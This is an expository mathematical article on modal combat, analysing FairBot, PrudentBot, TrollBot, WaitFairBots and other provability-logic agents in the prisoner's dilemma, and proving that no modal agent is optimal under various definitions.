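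If X and Y make the same move at every height against every modal agent, then every modal opponent responds to them in the same way, because its response depends only on those moves. X and Y then score the same against each opponent, as FairBot and JustBot do. So any two modal agents either tie against every modal opponent or each outscore the other against some opponent, which means that no modal agent dominates another.

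Both definitions based on dominance therefore still fail when the contest is restricted to modal agents. No agent dominates every rival, and no rival dominates any agent, not even CooperateBot. The 2014 paper concludes that any useful definition of optimality among modal agents must be weaker than total dominance.

### FairBot against PrudentBot

PrudentBot was meant to improve on FairBot, and among the four basic agents it does. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, while PrudentBot defects against it. Taking CooperateBot as W and n = 0 gives an opponent, Opponent 1, against which FairBot does better than PrudentBot. Opponent 1 cooperates with V exactly when PA proves that V cooperates with CooperateBot.

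FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot at every height, because CooperateBot always cooperates with FairBot. PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so Opponent 1 cooperates with FairBot at every height. PA proves this too, so FairBot cooperates with Opponent 1 and scores 2.

PrudentBot's moves take longer to settle. It cooperates with CooperateBot at heights 0 and 1 and defects from height 2 up. Opponent 1's move against PrudentBot settles at height 3, and PrudentBot's move against Opponent 1 settles at height 4.

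| Height | PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Opponent 1 against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against Opponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C |
| 3 | D | D | C |
| every later height | D | D | D |

PrudentBot defects against Opponent 1 because PA does not prove that Opponent 1 cooperates with PrudentBot, which is PrudentBot's first condition for cooperating. PrudentBot also checks how Opponent 1 treats DefectBot, and Opponent 1 passes this check. DefectBot never cooperates with CooperateBot, so Opponent 1 defects against DefectBot from height 1 up. Both players defect, and PrudentBot scores 1, while FairBot scores 2 against the same opponent.

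Arbital's statement that PrudentBot dominates FairBot therefore holds only among the four basic agents. The entry is about modal combat in general, and Opponent 1 is a modal agent, so the statement is false for modal agents as a whole. It also conflicts with the announcement of the 2013 preprint, where LaVictoire noted that some agents treat DefectBot, FairBot or even CooperateBot better than they treat PrudentBot.

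FairBot does not dominate PrudentBot either, since PrudentBot scores 3 against CooperateBot and FairBot scores 2. The general construction gives an opponent that widens the gap between their scores. Let S cooperate with V exactly when PA+2 proves that V defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot from height 2 up, so PA+2 proves this and S cooperates with PrudentBot. S also cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's check, and PrudentBot defects and scores 3. FairBot never defects against CooperateBot, so S defects against FairBot, which scores 1.

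TrollBot does better than FairBot against Opponent 1, scoring 3 to FairBot's 2. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot provably cooperates with CooperateBot, and Opponent 1 therefore cooperates with TrollBot. But TrollBot defects against Opponent 1, because Opponent 1 defects against DefectBot.

### Nothing PrudentBot does right is safe

PrudentBot was designed to defect against DefectBot and CooperateBot and to cooperate with FairBot. For each of these three moves, some modal opponent defects against PrudentBot because of it.

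| PrudentBot's move | Opponent that responds by defecting | PrudentBot's score | A higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects against DefectBot | TrollBot | 1 | CooperateBot, 2 |
| Defects against CooperateBot | Opponent 1 | 1 | FairBot, 2 |
| Cooperates with FairBot | Agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that you defect against FairBot | 1 | DefectBot, 3 |

Changing PrudentBot would not help, because the changed agent would have the same problem with different opponents. This is true even of a change that at first seems to have no downside. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that PrudentBot could use a much stronger system than PA+1 for its DefectBot test. It would then cooperate with more opponents and be no less safe, because it would still cooperate only with agents that provably cooperate with it.

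PrudentBot does worse than a version of itself that uses PA+2 for the DefectBot test when the opponent is a FairBot that looks for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. This FairBot ignores what its opponent does at height 0, so it cooperates with DefectBot at heights 0 and 1 and defects from height 2 up. The original PrudentBot's test ignores only height 0, so it fails because of the cooperation at height 1. PrudentBot therefore defects, and both players score 1. The new version's test ignores heights 0 and 1, so it passes, and both players cooperate and score 2.

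But the new version also starts defecting against CooperateBot one height later than the original. It cooperates with CooperateBot at heights 0, 1 and 2 and defects only from height 3 up, so PA+2 does not prove that it defects. The opponent S described above requires that proof before it cooperates, so it defects against the new version and cooperates with the original. Against S, the original scores 3 and the new version scores 1. LaVictoire and colleagues' remark is still correct, since they claim only that the change is safe, and a safe change can still make an agent score less than the original against some opponent.

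### Conduct towards a third party

These opponents are hard to deal with because their moves don't depend on how X plays against them. TrollBot's move, for example, depends entirely on how X plays against DefectBot. X's move against TrollBot therefore can't affect what TrollBot does, and defecting earns X one point more than cooperating. PrudentBot defects against both TrollBot and DefectBot, which is the better move in each match. It still gets 1 point instead of 3 against TrollBot, because TrollBot defects against agents that defect against DefectBot.

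An agent X can't get around this by cooperating with DefectBot only when TrollBot is in the contest. TrollBot's condition is about X's match with DefectBot, and X's move in that match can't depend on whether TrollBot exists. A program that reads code as text can partly avoid the problem by cooperating with the exact DefectBot that appears in TrollBot's code and defecting against every other program that always defects. It would then lose a point only if it met that exact DefectBot. A modal agent can't do this, because it must treat all provable defectors alike.

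So a low score against TrollBot may not be a failure of the agent. LaVictoire considered this in the preprint's announcement. An agent might be optimal in the sense that it makes the right decision in every match, even if some opponents punish it for right decisions in other matches. The proofs in this section don't settle whether that idea can be made precise, or whether anyone would submit a TrollBot. They show only that comparing scores opponent by opponent can't single out a best modal agent.

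Tests of how an agent treats third parties are not mere spite. PrudentBot uses one, and any modal agent needs one to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. PrudentBot and TrollBot check the same match but reward opposite results. A rule against opponents that refer to a third party would exclude TrollBot, Opponent 1 and JustBot, but also PrudentBot. It would leave only opponents of rank 0, which can respond only to how an agent treats them.

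## Is one agent best if opponents care only how they themselves are treated?

No modal agent is best even when every opponent has rank 0 and so responds only to how it is treated itself. Two opponents are enough to show this. One is FairBot. The other, Opponent 2, cooperates exactly when PA proves that the agent it faces defects against it:

Opponent 2(X) = C exactly when □[X(Opponent 2) = D].

An agent does best against FairBot by provably cooperating, which earns 2, the most anyone can get from an unexploitable opponent. It does best against Opponent 2 by provably defecting, which earns 3. LaVictoire and Herreshoff worked out, in a slightly different setting, why no modal agent can do both.

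### The move at height 0

Every box is true at height 0, and a modal agent's variables are all inside boxes, so at that height the agent makes the same move against every opponent.

FairBot cooperates with X only if X cooperates with it at every height, including 0. Opponent 2 cooperates with X only if X defects against it at every height. If X's move at height 0 is C, Opponent 2 defects from height 1 up, so X scores at most 1 against it, while DefectBot scores 3. If X's move at height 0 is D, FairBot defects from height 1 up, so X scores at most 1 against it, while CooperateBot scores 2. Therefore, no modal agent does best against both.

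PrudentBot's match with Opponent 2 shows how an agent can make the right move and still miss the reward.

| Height | PrudentBot | Opponent 2 | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | no lower heights to check |
| 1 | C | D | PrudentBot cooperated at 0 |
| 2 | D | D | Opponent 2 defected at 1 |
| every later height | D | D | the same reasons still apply |

PrudentBot does defect against Opponent 2, which is what Opponent 2 rewards. But PrudentBot cooperates at height 0, so PA does not prove that it defects, and Opponent 2 therefore defects too.

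Something similar can happen with FairBot. Consider the agent whose formula is ¬□⊥, the reverse of the □⊥ agent. It really cooperates with everyone, but it defects at height 0. FairBot therefore defects against it, and the ¬□⊥ agent scores 0.

| | Against FairBot | Against Opponent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
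| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

*Modal SAT*, the first in a series of posts, asks for the greatest total score that one modal agent can get by playing each agent on a fixed list of modal agents once. For the two opponents here, the answer is 4, because an agent that cooperates at height 0 gets at most 2 + 1 = 3, and one that defects at height 0 gets at most 1 + 3 = 4. The highest scores against the two opponents, 2 and 3, add up to 5, but no modal agent gets both.

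The pair also makes two of Arbital's virtues, mutual cooperation and exploitation, conflict in a new way. CooperateBot allows either result, but FairBot and Opponent 2 each allow only one. No agent can exploit FairBot, and no agent can reach mutual cooperation with Opponent 2, which cooperates only with defectors. A modal agent still has to give up one of the two virtues against this pair.

### What the pair depends on

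The argument covers only modal agents. A program that defects against Opponent 2's exact code and cooperates with every other program scores 2 against FairBot and 3 against Opponent 2, because PA can prove how it treats each opponent by comparing texts. In contrast, no program of any kind does best against both DefectBot and TrollBot.

The argument also works for systems stronger than PA, as long as both opponents use the same one. Suppose both look for proofs in PA+n, so they ignore what X does below height n. Up to and including height n, neither has anything to check, so both cooperate with everyone. X's move at height n depends only on lower heights, where the two opponents behave identically, so X makes the same move against both. But FairBot needs X to cooperate at height n, and Opponent 2 needs X to defect there.

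If the two opponents use different proof systems, one agent can do best against both. Suppose FairBot uses PA as usual and Opponent 2 uses PA+2. Opponent 2 cooperates with DefectBot at every height. PrudentBot's check of how Opponent 2 treats DefectBot ignores height 0 but covers height 1, so PrudentBot defects against Opponent 2 from height 2 up. Opponent 2 ignores heights 0 and 1, so it finds only defection and cooperates. PrudentBot scores 3 against Opponent 2 and still scores 2 against FairBot, the best possible score against each.

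PrudentBot manages this only by using a third party. If FairBot and Opponent 2 both cooperate with a rank-0 agent X, they do so at every height, whichever systems they use. X's action depends only on how its opponent treats it, so X acts the same way against both, although FairBot rewards cooperation and Opponent 2 rewards defection. So a rank-0 agent can never do best against both.

### The original form with two universes

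LaVictoire stated the result for an agent that faces a decision problem instead of an opponent. The agent chooses between two actions, a and b, and a formula called a universe determines whether the outcome is good or bad.

- In Universe 1, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action a.
- In Universe 2, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action b.

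A modal decision theory is a rule that chooses an action based on what PA can prove about the universe. As with modal agents, all its variables are inside boxes. The rule "always take a" gets the good outcome in Universe 1, and "always take b" gets it in Universe 2, but no modal decision theory gets it in both.

The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let T be any modal decision theory. If PA is inconsistent, every box is true, so T takes the same action in both universes. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves:

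□⊥ → T takes the same action in Universe 1 and Universe 2.

Therefore PA also proves the reverse:

T takes a in Universe 1 and b in Universe 2 → ¬□⊥.

Now suppose that T gets the good outcome in both universes. By the definition of the universes, PA proves that T takes a in Universe 1 and b in Universe 2. Together with the previous line, this means PA proves ¬□⊥, which states PA's own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out if PA is consistent.

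This is the height argument in another form, since height 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's own move affects its score directly, but in the two universes the action matters only through what PA can prove about it. The obstacle therefore doesn't come from the temptation to defect. LaVictoire was showing the limit of an optimality theorem for decision theories, which covers problems whose outcome depends on the action itself and not on a prediction of it.

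### A FairBot that waits

Opponent 2 is an odd program to submit. It cooperates only with agents that defect against it, so it scores 0 every time it cooperates. Someone might therefore admit only rank-0 opponents that are also unexploitable. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of agents that meet this stricter condition and still rule out a best agent. For each whole number K, WaitFairBot_K has the formula

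WaitFairBot_K(X) = C exactly when ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K) = C).

WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at heights 0 to K, because ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is false there. The rest of its formula requires a proof in PA+K that X cooperates. From height K+1 up, WaitFairBot_K cooperates exactly when X has cooperated at every lower height from K onwards, so a single defection by X at height K or later makes it defect at all greater heights. It never cooperates with a defector, provided that PA+K proves only truths.

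Here is WaitFairBot_1 against an ordinary FairBot.

| Height | WaitFairBot_1 | FairBot | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | WaitFairBot_1 waits; FairBot has nothing to check |
| 1 | D | D | WaitFairBot_1 waits; it defected at 0 |
| 2 | D | D | FairBot defected at 1 |
| every later height | D | D | each has defected at a height that the other checks |

Both agents would cooperate with a provable cooperator, but they end up defecting against each other. FairBot responds to WaitFairBot_1's defection at height 0, and is already defecting by the time WaitFairBot_1 starts checking.

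A FairBot that looks for proofs in PA+2 ignores heights 0 and 1, and it does better.

| Height | WaitFairBot_1 | FairBot using PA+2 | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | WaitFairBot_1 waits; FairBot has nothing to check |
| 1 | D | C | WaitFairBot_1 waits; FairBot ignores height 0 |
| 2 | C | C | FairBot cooperated at 1; FairBot ignores heights 0 and 1 |
| 3 | C | C | each has cooperated at every height that the other checks |
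| every later height | C | C | the same reason still applies |

A FairBot that uses PA+n reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K exactly when n is at least K+1. Such a FairBot ignores all heights below n, so if n is at least K+1, it ignores every height at which WaitFairBot_K waits. It therefore cooperates throughout the wait. WaitFairBot_K starts to cooperate at height K+1, and both cooperate at every height after that.

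If n is K or less, FairBot checks height n, where WaitFairBot_K is still waiting and therefore defects, so FairBot defects from height n+1 up. WaitFairBot_K checks all heights from K up, so it finds one of FairBot's defections and eventually defects too. When n equals K, FairBot still cooperates at height K, so WaitFairBot_K cooperates at height K+1. But FairBot defects at K+1, so WaitFairBot_K defects from K+2 up.

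### Why every agent that defects against DefectBot eventually fails

For any given K, some version of FairBot can reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K. But Barasz and colleagues claim that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to do so once K is large enough. They omit the proof, explaining in a footnote that it had grown out of proportion to the section, but a short proof exists.

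Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Their match settles, so there is a height N from which X always defects against DefectBot. Choose any K that is at least N. WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at heights 0 to K, just as DefectBot does. X's move at height K depends only on its opponent's moves below K, against X and against X's third parties, and both opponents make the same moves there. X defects against DefectBot at height K, so it also defects against WaitFairBot_K at that height. WaitFairBot_K requires cooperation at height K, so it defects against X at every height, and the two never reach mutual cooperation.

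CooperateBot does reach it, because it cooperates at every height, including K. It scores 2, the maximum, against every WaitFairBot, but 0 against DefectBot. So no modal agent is best against both DefectBot and all the WaitFairBots, even though every one of these opponents has rank 0 and is unexploitable.

The footnote sketches a longer proof that starts from a known theorem about Kripke frames, finds the height from which X defects against DefectBot, and then shows by induction on agents and their subformulas that X defects against WaitFairBot_K for every greater K. The induction is unnecessary because X's move at height K depends only on lower heights. If "X defects" refers to the result of the match, the claim about WaitFairBot_K is false for some agents.

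The agent E cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. DefectBot provably defects against CooperateBot, so E defects against DefectBot at every height. The table shows E's match with WaitFairBot_1.

| Height | WaitFairBot_1 against CooperateBot | E against WaitFairBot_1 | WaitFairBot_1 against E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D | D |
| 1 | D | D | D |
| 2 | C | D | D |
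| 3 | C | C | D |
| every later height | C | C | D |

WaitFairBot_1 starts cooperating with CooperateBot at height 2, so E cooperates with WaitFairBot_1 from height 3 up. But E defected at height 1, so WaitFairBot_1 defects forever, and E scores 0 for cooperating with a defector. Barasz and colleagues' claim in the main text still holds, because they claim only that the two agents fail to cooperate mutually, and X's defection at height K is enough for that.

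### How much waiting an agent can do

The proof also works at height K+1. X's move there depends on heights 0 to K, where WaitFairBot_K still behaves like DefectBot, and WaitFairBot_K also requires X to cooperate at that height. So an agent that defects against DefectBot from height N up fails against WaitFairBot_K for every K from N−1 up. For a FairBot that uses PA+n, N is n+1, so this means it fails for every K from n up, which matches the direct calculation.

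The number of boxes in an agent's formula limits how large N can be. DefectBot's moves never change, so only the truth of the agent's own boxes can change from one height to the next, and each box can switch only once. If no box switches between two consecutive heights, the calculation repeats and no box ever switches again. An agent with b boxes has therefore settled against DefectBot by height b. If it settles on defection, it fails against WaitFairBot_K for every K from b−1 up. Barasz and colleagues describe the problem as a modal agent's "finite amount of predictive power", which can be too little against complicated or slow-moving opponents.

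*Modal SAT self cooperation*, a later post in the same series as *Modal SAT*, uses this limit. Suppose a modal agent gets every agent on one list to cooperate with it and defects against every agent on another list. The post argues that some modal agent does the same and also cooperates with itself. The new agent has to recognise its copies without changing how it plays against the listed agents. It does this with two test agents that ignore their opponents, one switching from defection to cooperation at height n and the other at height n+1. If n is larger than the total number of boxes in the listed agents, none of them can treat the two test agents differently. The new agent can, which lets its copies recognise it.

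Making an agent more patient can lose it PrudentBot's cooperation. PrudentBot cooperates only with agents that PA+1 proves defect against DefectBot, that is, agents that defect against it at every height from 1 up. By the bound above, no such agent gets cooperation from any WaitFairBot, including WaitFairBot_0. So no modal agent gets 2 points from both PrudentBot and WaitFairBot_0, although each of these opponents gives 2 points to some agent. A FairBot that uses PA+2 gets cooperation from WaitFairBot_1 but fails PrudentBot's test, because it cooperates with DefectBot at heights 0, 1 and 2.

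A FairBot that uses a strong enough system does best against DefectBot and a finite number of WaitFairBots, so these opponents do not rule out a best agent. It takes infinitely many WaitFairBots to rule out every modal agent that defects against DefectBot. By contrast, just two opponents, FairBot and Opponent 2, are enough to rule out every modal agent.

Matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ, has no such pair. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that for any finite list of modal agents there is a modal agent that beats them all. The winner keeps choosing the move that beats what its opponent did one height earlier, and stops updating only after a height by which every agent on the list has settled. Its wrong moves at low heights do no harm, because only the final pair of moves counts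 and the opponent settles whatever the winner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a high score depends on getting the opponent to cooperate, and the opponent may base its choice on what an agent does at height 0, before that agent has learned anything about it. Matching pennies still has no best modal agent, since any winner of this kind loses to an agent that waits longer.

### Waiting without limit

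An agent that never gives up on a slow opponent would not solve the problem. It would have to cooperate with WaitFairBot_K at height K, for every K. If its move at each height depends only on lower heights, it would then also have to cooperate with DefectBot at height K, for every K, and so would never defect against DefectBot. Allowing infinitely complex rules does not help. For example, an agent that copies its opponent's previous move defects at height 1 after any defection at height 0, and every WaitFairBot ends up defecting against it.

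*Infinite Modal Combat* (Kramár, 2015) considers a more ambitious agent called TailBot, which would settle on cooperation against exactly those opponents that settle on cooperation against it. Kramár calls it the holy grail of modal combat and argues that it cannot exist. If it did, one could build EpimenidesBot, which defects under exactly the condition that makes TailBot cooperate. Two copies of EpimenidesBot make the same moves against each other. If they settled on cooperation, each would have to defect, and if they settled on defection, each would have to cooperate, so the match would have no result.

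Kramár also shows that infinite families of agents can have results that nobody knows how to calculate. One such agent cooperates with itself only if it can prove the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory. Other infinite agents are easy to compute, yet differ from every ordinary modal agent. Kramár leaves open whether a natural extension of modal combat would include the easy ones but exclude the hard ones.

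A FairBot with a stronger proof system can cooperate with every WaitFairBot. PA+ω combines the axioms of PA+n for every n. Let F be a FairBot that looks for proofs in PA+ω. F defects against DefectBot, assuming that PA+ω proves only truths. Suppose that PA+K proves that F cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. Then WaitFairBot_K cooperates with F if PA+K is consistent. PA+ω includes the consistency of PA+K as an axiom, so it proves that WaitFairBot_K cooperates, and F therefore cooperates. This argument can be formalized in PA+K, so by Löb's theorem PA+K proves outright that F cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. Both agents therefore cooperate for every K.

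F is not a modal agent, because no formula with finitely many boxes can use all the axioms of PA+ω. F also has its own slow opponent, which defects if PA+ω is inconsistent and otherwise cooperates only with agents that PA+ω proves to cooperate with it. To cooperate, F would need a proof in PA+ω that this opponent cooperates. Such a proof would also show in PA+ω that PA+ω is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out, so F defects. A FairBot with a still stronger system could cooperate with that opponent, but it would have a slower opponent in turn. Kramár expects much the same when EpimenidesBot plays itself beyond the finite heights, where the outcome probably depends on whether the players or the procedure that judges them can use the higher ordinals, the numbers that continue the count after all the finite ones.

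## Does any weaker notion of the best modal agent survive?

An agent that isn't the best against some opponents could still have the highest total score over a list of them. Here are the scores of the four basic agents against one another and against TrollBot, Opponent 1 and Opponent 2.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TrollBot | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
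| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

When each opponent appears exactly once, three agents tie at 11 and CooperateBot scores 8. If some opponents appear more often, any of the four agents can win.

| Change to the list | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
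|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent 2 appears twice | 8 | **14** | 12 | 12 |
| Opponent 1 appears twice | 10 | 12 | **13** | 12 |
| CooperateBot and FairBot each appear twice | 12 | 15 | 15 | **16** |
| TrollBot appears five times | **16** | 15 | 15 | 15 |

PrudentBot outscores FairBot when CooperateBots outnumber copies of Opponent 1. It outscores DefectBot when FairBots and PrudentBots combined are more than twice as numerous as copies of Opponent 2. Adding DefectBots or TrollBots doesn't change the ranking of PrudentBot, FairBot and DefectBot, because all three score 1 against either.

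None of the four is the best modal agent even for the original list, because a modal agent tailored to that list can score 12. This agent plays like FairBot, except that from height 5 up it defects against any opponent that provably cooperates with TrollBot and can be proved in PA+1 to defect against DefectBot. Only Opponent 1 fits that description. Opponent 1 cooperates with the agent because the agent cooperates with CooperateBot, so the agent scores 3 by defecting against Opponent 1.

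Averaging over all modal agents would avoid the need to pick a list of opponents. But there are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight, and someone has to decide which count for more.

Fixing the weights doesn't guarantee a best agent either. A finite list of opponents always has one, since only finitely many totals are possible, but an infinite list may not. Suppose half of all opponents are DefectBots, a quarter are WaitFairBot_0, an eighth are WaitFairBot_1, and so on. A FairBot that uses PA+n scores 1 against DefectBot, 2 against each WaitFairBot_K with K below n, and 1 against the rest. Its average is 1.5 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which rises toward 1.5 as n grows. No modal agent reaches 1.5, so none is best. An agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough, and one that cooperates with DefectBot averages at most 1.

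### Which opponents are natural?

Averages depend on the mix of opponents, so it matters which opponents an agent would really meet. Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot "good enough" because they don't expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally. They do expect CooperateBots, and give a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would prefer to stay at home, where you won't infect anyone. The virus could mutate and make you so ill that you go to hospital, where it has a small chance of starting an outbreak. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating. Nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

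The example supports PrudentBot over FairBot, since that comparison depends on how common CooperateBots are. Barasz and colleagues add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, but such a virus would no longer be a CooperateBot.

PrudentBot scores 2 against JustBot, and no modal agent can score more, so JustBot is not a problem for the "good enough" claim. TrollBot is a problem, so a formal version of the claim would need a definition of "natural" that includes the four basic agents but excludes TrollBot. It would also need a proof that PrudentBot gets the highest possible score against every opponent that fits the definition. Barasz and colleagues wonder whether there is an elegant way to formalize this reasoning.

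Counting only rank-0 opponents as natural doesn't work, because that excludes PrudentBot and includes Opponent 2, against which PrudentBot does worse than DefectBot does. If we also require opponents to be unexploitable, we exclude Opponent 2 but also CooperateBot, which the cold virus was supposed to represent. The WaitFairBots still qualify, and PrudentBot does worse against each of them than CooperateBot does.

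One could reply that nobody would write a WaitFairBot, and count only the four basic agents as natural opponents. PrudentBot gets the highest possible score against each of the four, which no rank-0 agent (one that doesn't consider how its opponent plays against third parties) can do. Barasz and colleagues proved that a rank-0 agent that reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. A rank-0 agent therefore scores at most 4 in total against those two, either 2 + 2 by cooperating with both or 1 + 3 by defecting against both, while PrudentBot scores 5.

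But the list of four is fragile, because it includes only one version of FairBot. Barasz and colleagues treat a FairBot's choice of proof system as a detail, noting that FairBots with different systems still cooperate with each other, and can do so even when the systems contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA+1 seems as natural as one that uses PA, yet PrudentBot gets the PA+1 version to cooperate only after switching to PA+2 for the DefectBot test.

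No such switch is enough for every FairBot. Let FairBot_n be the FairBot that uses PA+n, and let X be any modal agent that defects against CooperateBot. X always defects against CooperateBot from some height N up, so take any n ≥ N. FairBot_n ignores heights below n, so it cooperates with everyone up to and including height n, just as CooperateBot does. X's move at height n depends only on lower heights, so X defects against FairBot_n there, as it does against CooperateBot. At every height above n, FairBot_n checks X's move at height n and therefore defects.

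So no modal agent is best against both CooperateBot and all the FairBots. This reverses the WaitFairBot argument, since FairBot_n looks like CooperateBot for a long time, whereas a WaitFairBot looks like DefectBot. These opponents are also much harder to dismiss as unnatural than the WaitFairBots.

For any finite set of these FairBots, together with CooperateBot, DefectBot and PrudentBot, some version of PrudentBot still gets the highest possible score against every one of them. It only needs a strong enough proof system for its DefectBot test. Someone who knows how strong the opponents' proof systems are can therefore submit a best agent, but without that knowledge they have to guess.

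### Equilibrium in place of optimality

No agent is best against everyone, but some pairs of agents are in equilibrium. FairBot and PrudentBot are one such pair, because each scores 2 and neither player can score more against an unexploitable opponent. Their equilibrium is also *strong*, which means that no group of players can all gain by switching together. If both players switched, one could get more than 2 only by exploiting the other, who would get 0. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because its only equilibrium is mutual defection and both players would gain by switching to cooperation.

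Among modal agents, requiring a strong equilibrium rules out a pair of DefectBots, which ordinary equilibrium allows, but it doesn't identify a best agent. An agent is in strong equilibrium with a copy of itself exactly when it cooperates with the copy and no other agent can exploit it. FairBot and PrudentBot both meet this condition, and so do all the FairBots that use PA+n, even though they differ in how they treat slow opponents. The condition doesn't depend on how an agent treats CooperateBot, which was the reason for preferring PrudentBot to FairBot.

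Equilibrium might still help to define natural opponents. Someone who expects to meet copies of their own program has little reason to submit one that defects against its copies or that others can exploit. This criterion would exclude most of the troublesome agents. Opponent 1 is exploitable, while TrollBot, Opponent 2 and the WaitFairBots defect against their own copies. The WaitFairBots do so because WaitFairBot_K is still waiting at height K, which its copy checks.

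Two agents that pass the test are enough to rule out a best agent again. Both are variants of agents described above.

- **KindBot** cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with KindBot and that X cooperates with CooperateBot.
- **StrictBot** cooperates with X exactly when X meets PrudentBot's two conditions, applied to StrictBot, and PA+2 proves that X defects against CooperateBot.

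Neither KindBot nor StrictBot is exploitable, since each cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. KindBot cooperates with CooperateBot at every height, so it also cooperates with its own copies. StrictBot defects against DefectBot from height 1 up and against CooperateBot from height 2 up, so its copies pass all its tests.

| | Against KindBot | Against StrictBot |
|---|---|---|
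| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 2 |

The highest possible score against each opponent is 2, but no program of any kind can get it from both, because it would have to provably cooperate with CooperateBot and provably defect against it. PrudentBot's move depends on how its opponent treats DefectBot, so anyone who objects that an agent should ignore how its opponent treats CooperateBot has to explain why one test is natural and the other is not.

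Outside the prisoner's dilemma, even a strong equilibrium may not exist. In matching pennies, for any finite list of modal agents, some modal agent beats them all. An equilibrium is still impossible if the players choose their agents by lottery. Modal agents can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so some finite set of them accounts for, say, 99 per cent of any lottery, and the other player can submit an agent that beats that whole set. Either player could therefore win almost every time against the other's lottery, and since both cannot do so at once, no pair of lotteries is in equilibrium.

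Division games fail for a different reason. Suppose three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if at least two of them propose it. Whatever the division, two pirates can both get more by agreeing to split the share of the one who has the most. Having the pirates submit modal agents doesn't help, because those two can submit agents that always make the agreed proposal.

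The prisoner's dilemma itself no longer has this advantage if the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 3 to 10. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium and still get 2 each. But if each player instead tossed a coin to choose between CooperateBot and DefectBot, each would average (2 + 10 + 0 + 1)/4, or 3.25. This game has an equilibrium worth 5 to each player, but it requires the players to choose at random among agents of unlimited rank.

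### When reading the opponent costs something

So far, agents have searched for proofs without penalty. Suppose instead that each player's payoff falls by a small amount ε for each level of *depth* in their agent. An agent's depth is the largest number of boxes nested inside one another in its formula, or the depth of its deepest third party if that is greater. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0, FairBot has depth 1, and PrudentBot has depth 2 because its second condition has a box within a box.

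Even a tiny fee ε breaks the equilibrium between two FairBots, because either player can switch to CooperateBot, which still gets FairBot's cooperation and saves ε. DefectBot is the best reply to both CooperateBot and DefectBot. The best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which has a lower fee and gets the same cooperation. Among the four basic agents, two DefectBots are the only pair in equilibrium, so it seems cooperation can't survive.

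A weaker notion survives if the players choose their agents by lottery. For any ε below ⅓, a lottery that picks CooperateBot with probability ε, PrudentBot with probability ε/2 and FairBot otherwise is in equilibrium with itself. With ε = 0.1, the lottery picks CooperateBot 10 per cent of the time, PrudentBot 5 per cent and FairBot 85 per cent. The table shows what each agent earns against an opponent drawn from this lottery.

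| | Average score | Fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| **FairBot** | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| **DefectBot** | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

No other modal agent scores above 1.9 after fees. PrudentBot's 2.1 is the highest possible score before fees, since it exploits CooperateBot and gets cooperation from the other two. An agent of depth 2 or more therefore can't beat it. The only agents of depth 0 are CooperateBot and DefectBot. An agent of depth 1 would have to score more than 2 before its fee, so it would have to defect against CooperateBot and still get FairBot to cooperate.

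No agent of depth 1 can keep FairBot's cooperation while defecting against CooperateBot, even if it considers how its opponent plays against third parties. FairBot cooperates with everyone at height 0, so an agent's move at height 1 is the same against FairBot as against CooperateBot. To keep FairBot's cooperation, the agent must cooperate with it at height 1, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot there. Since the agent has no nested boxes and CooperateBot's moves never change, the agent's move against CooperateBot can't change after height 1. The limit on rank-0 agents therefore also applies to depth-1 agents of higher rank.

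The lottery works because each agent in it keeps another in check. When almost everyone submits FairBot, CooperateBot earns slightly more because it pays no fee, so it spreads. Once its share exceeds ε, PrudentBot earns more than FairBot by exploiting it. Once PrudentBot's share exceeds ε/2, CooperateBot earns less than FairBot. As CooperateBot becomes rare, PrudentBot gains too little from exploiting it to cover the extra fee. If more successful agents become more common over time, the shares can therefore cycle instead of settling. DefectBots stay rare as long as CooperateBots make up less than about half of the population.

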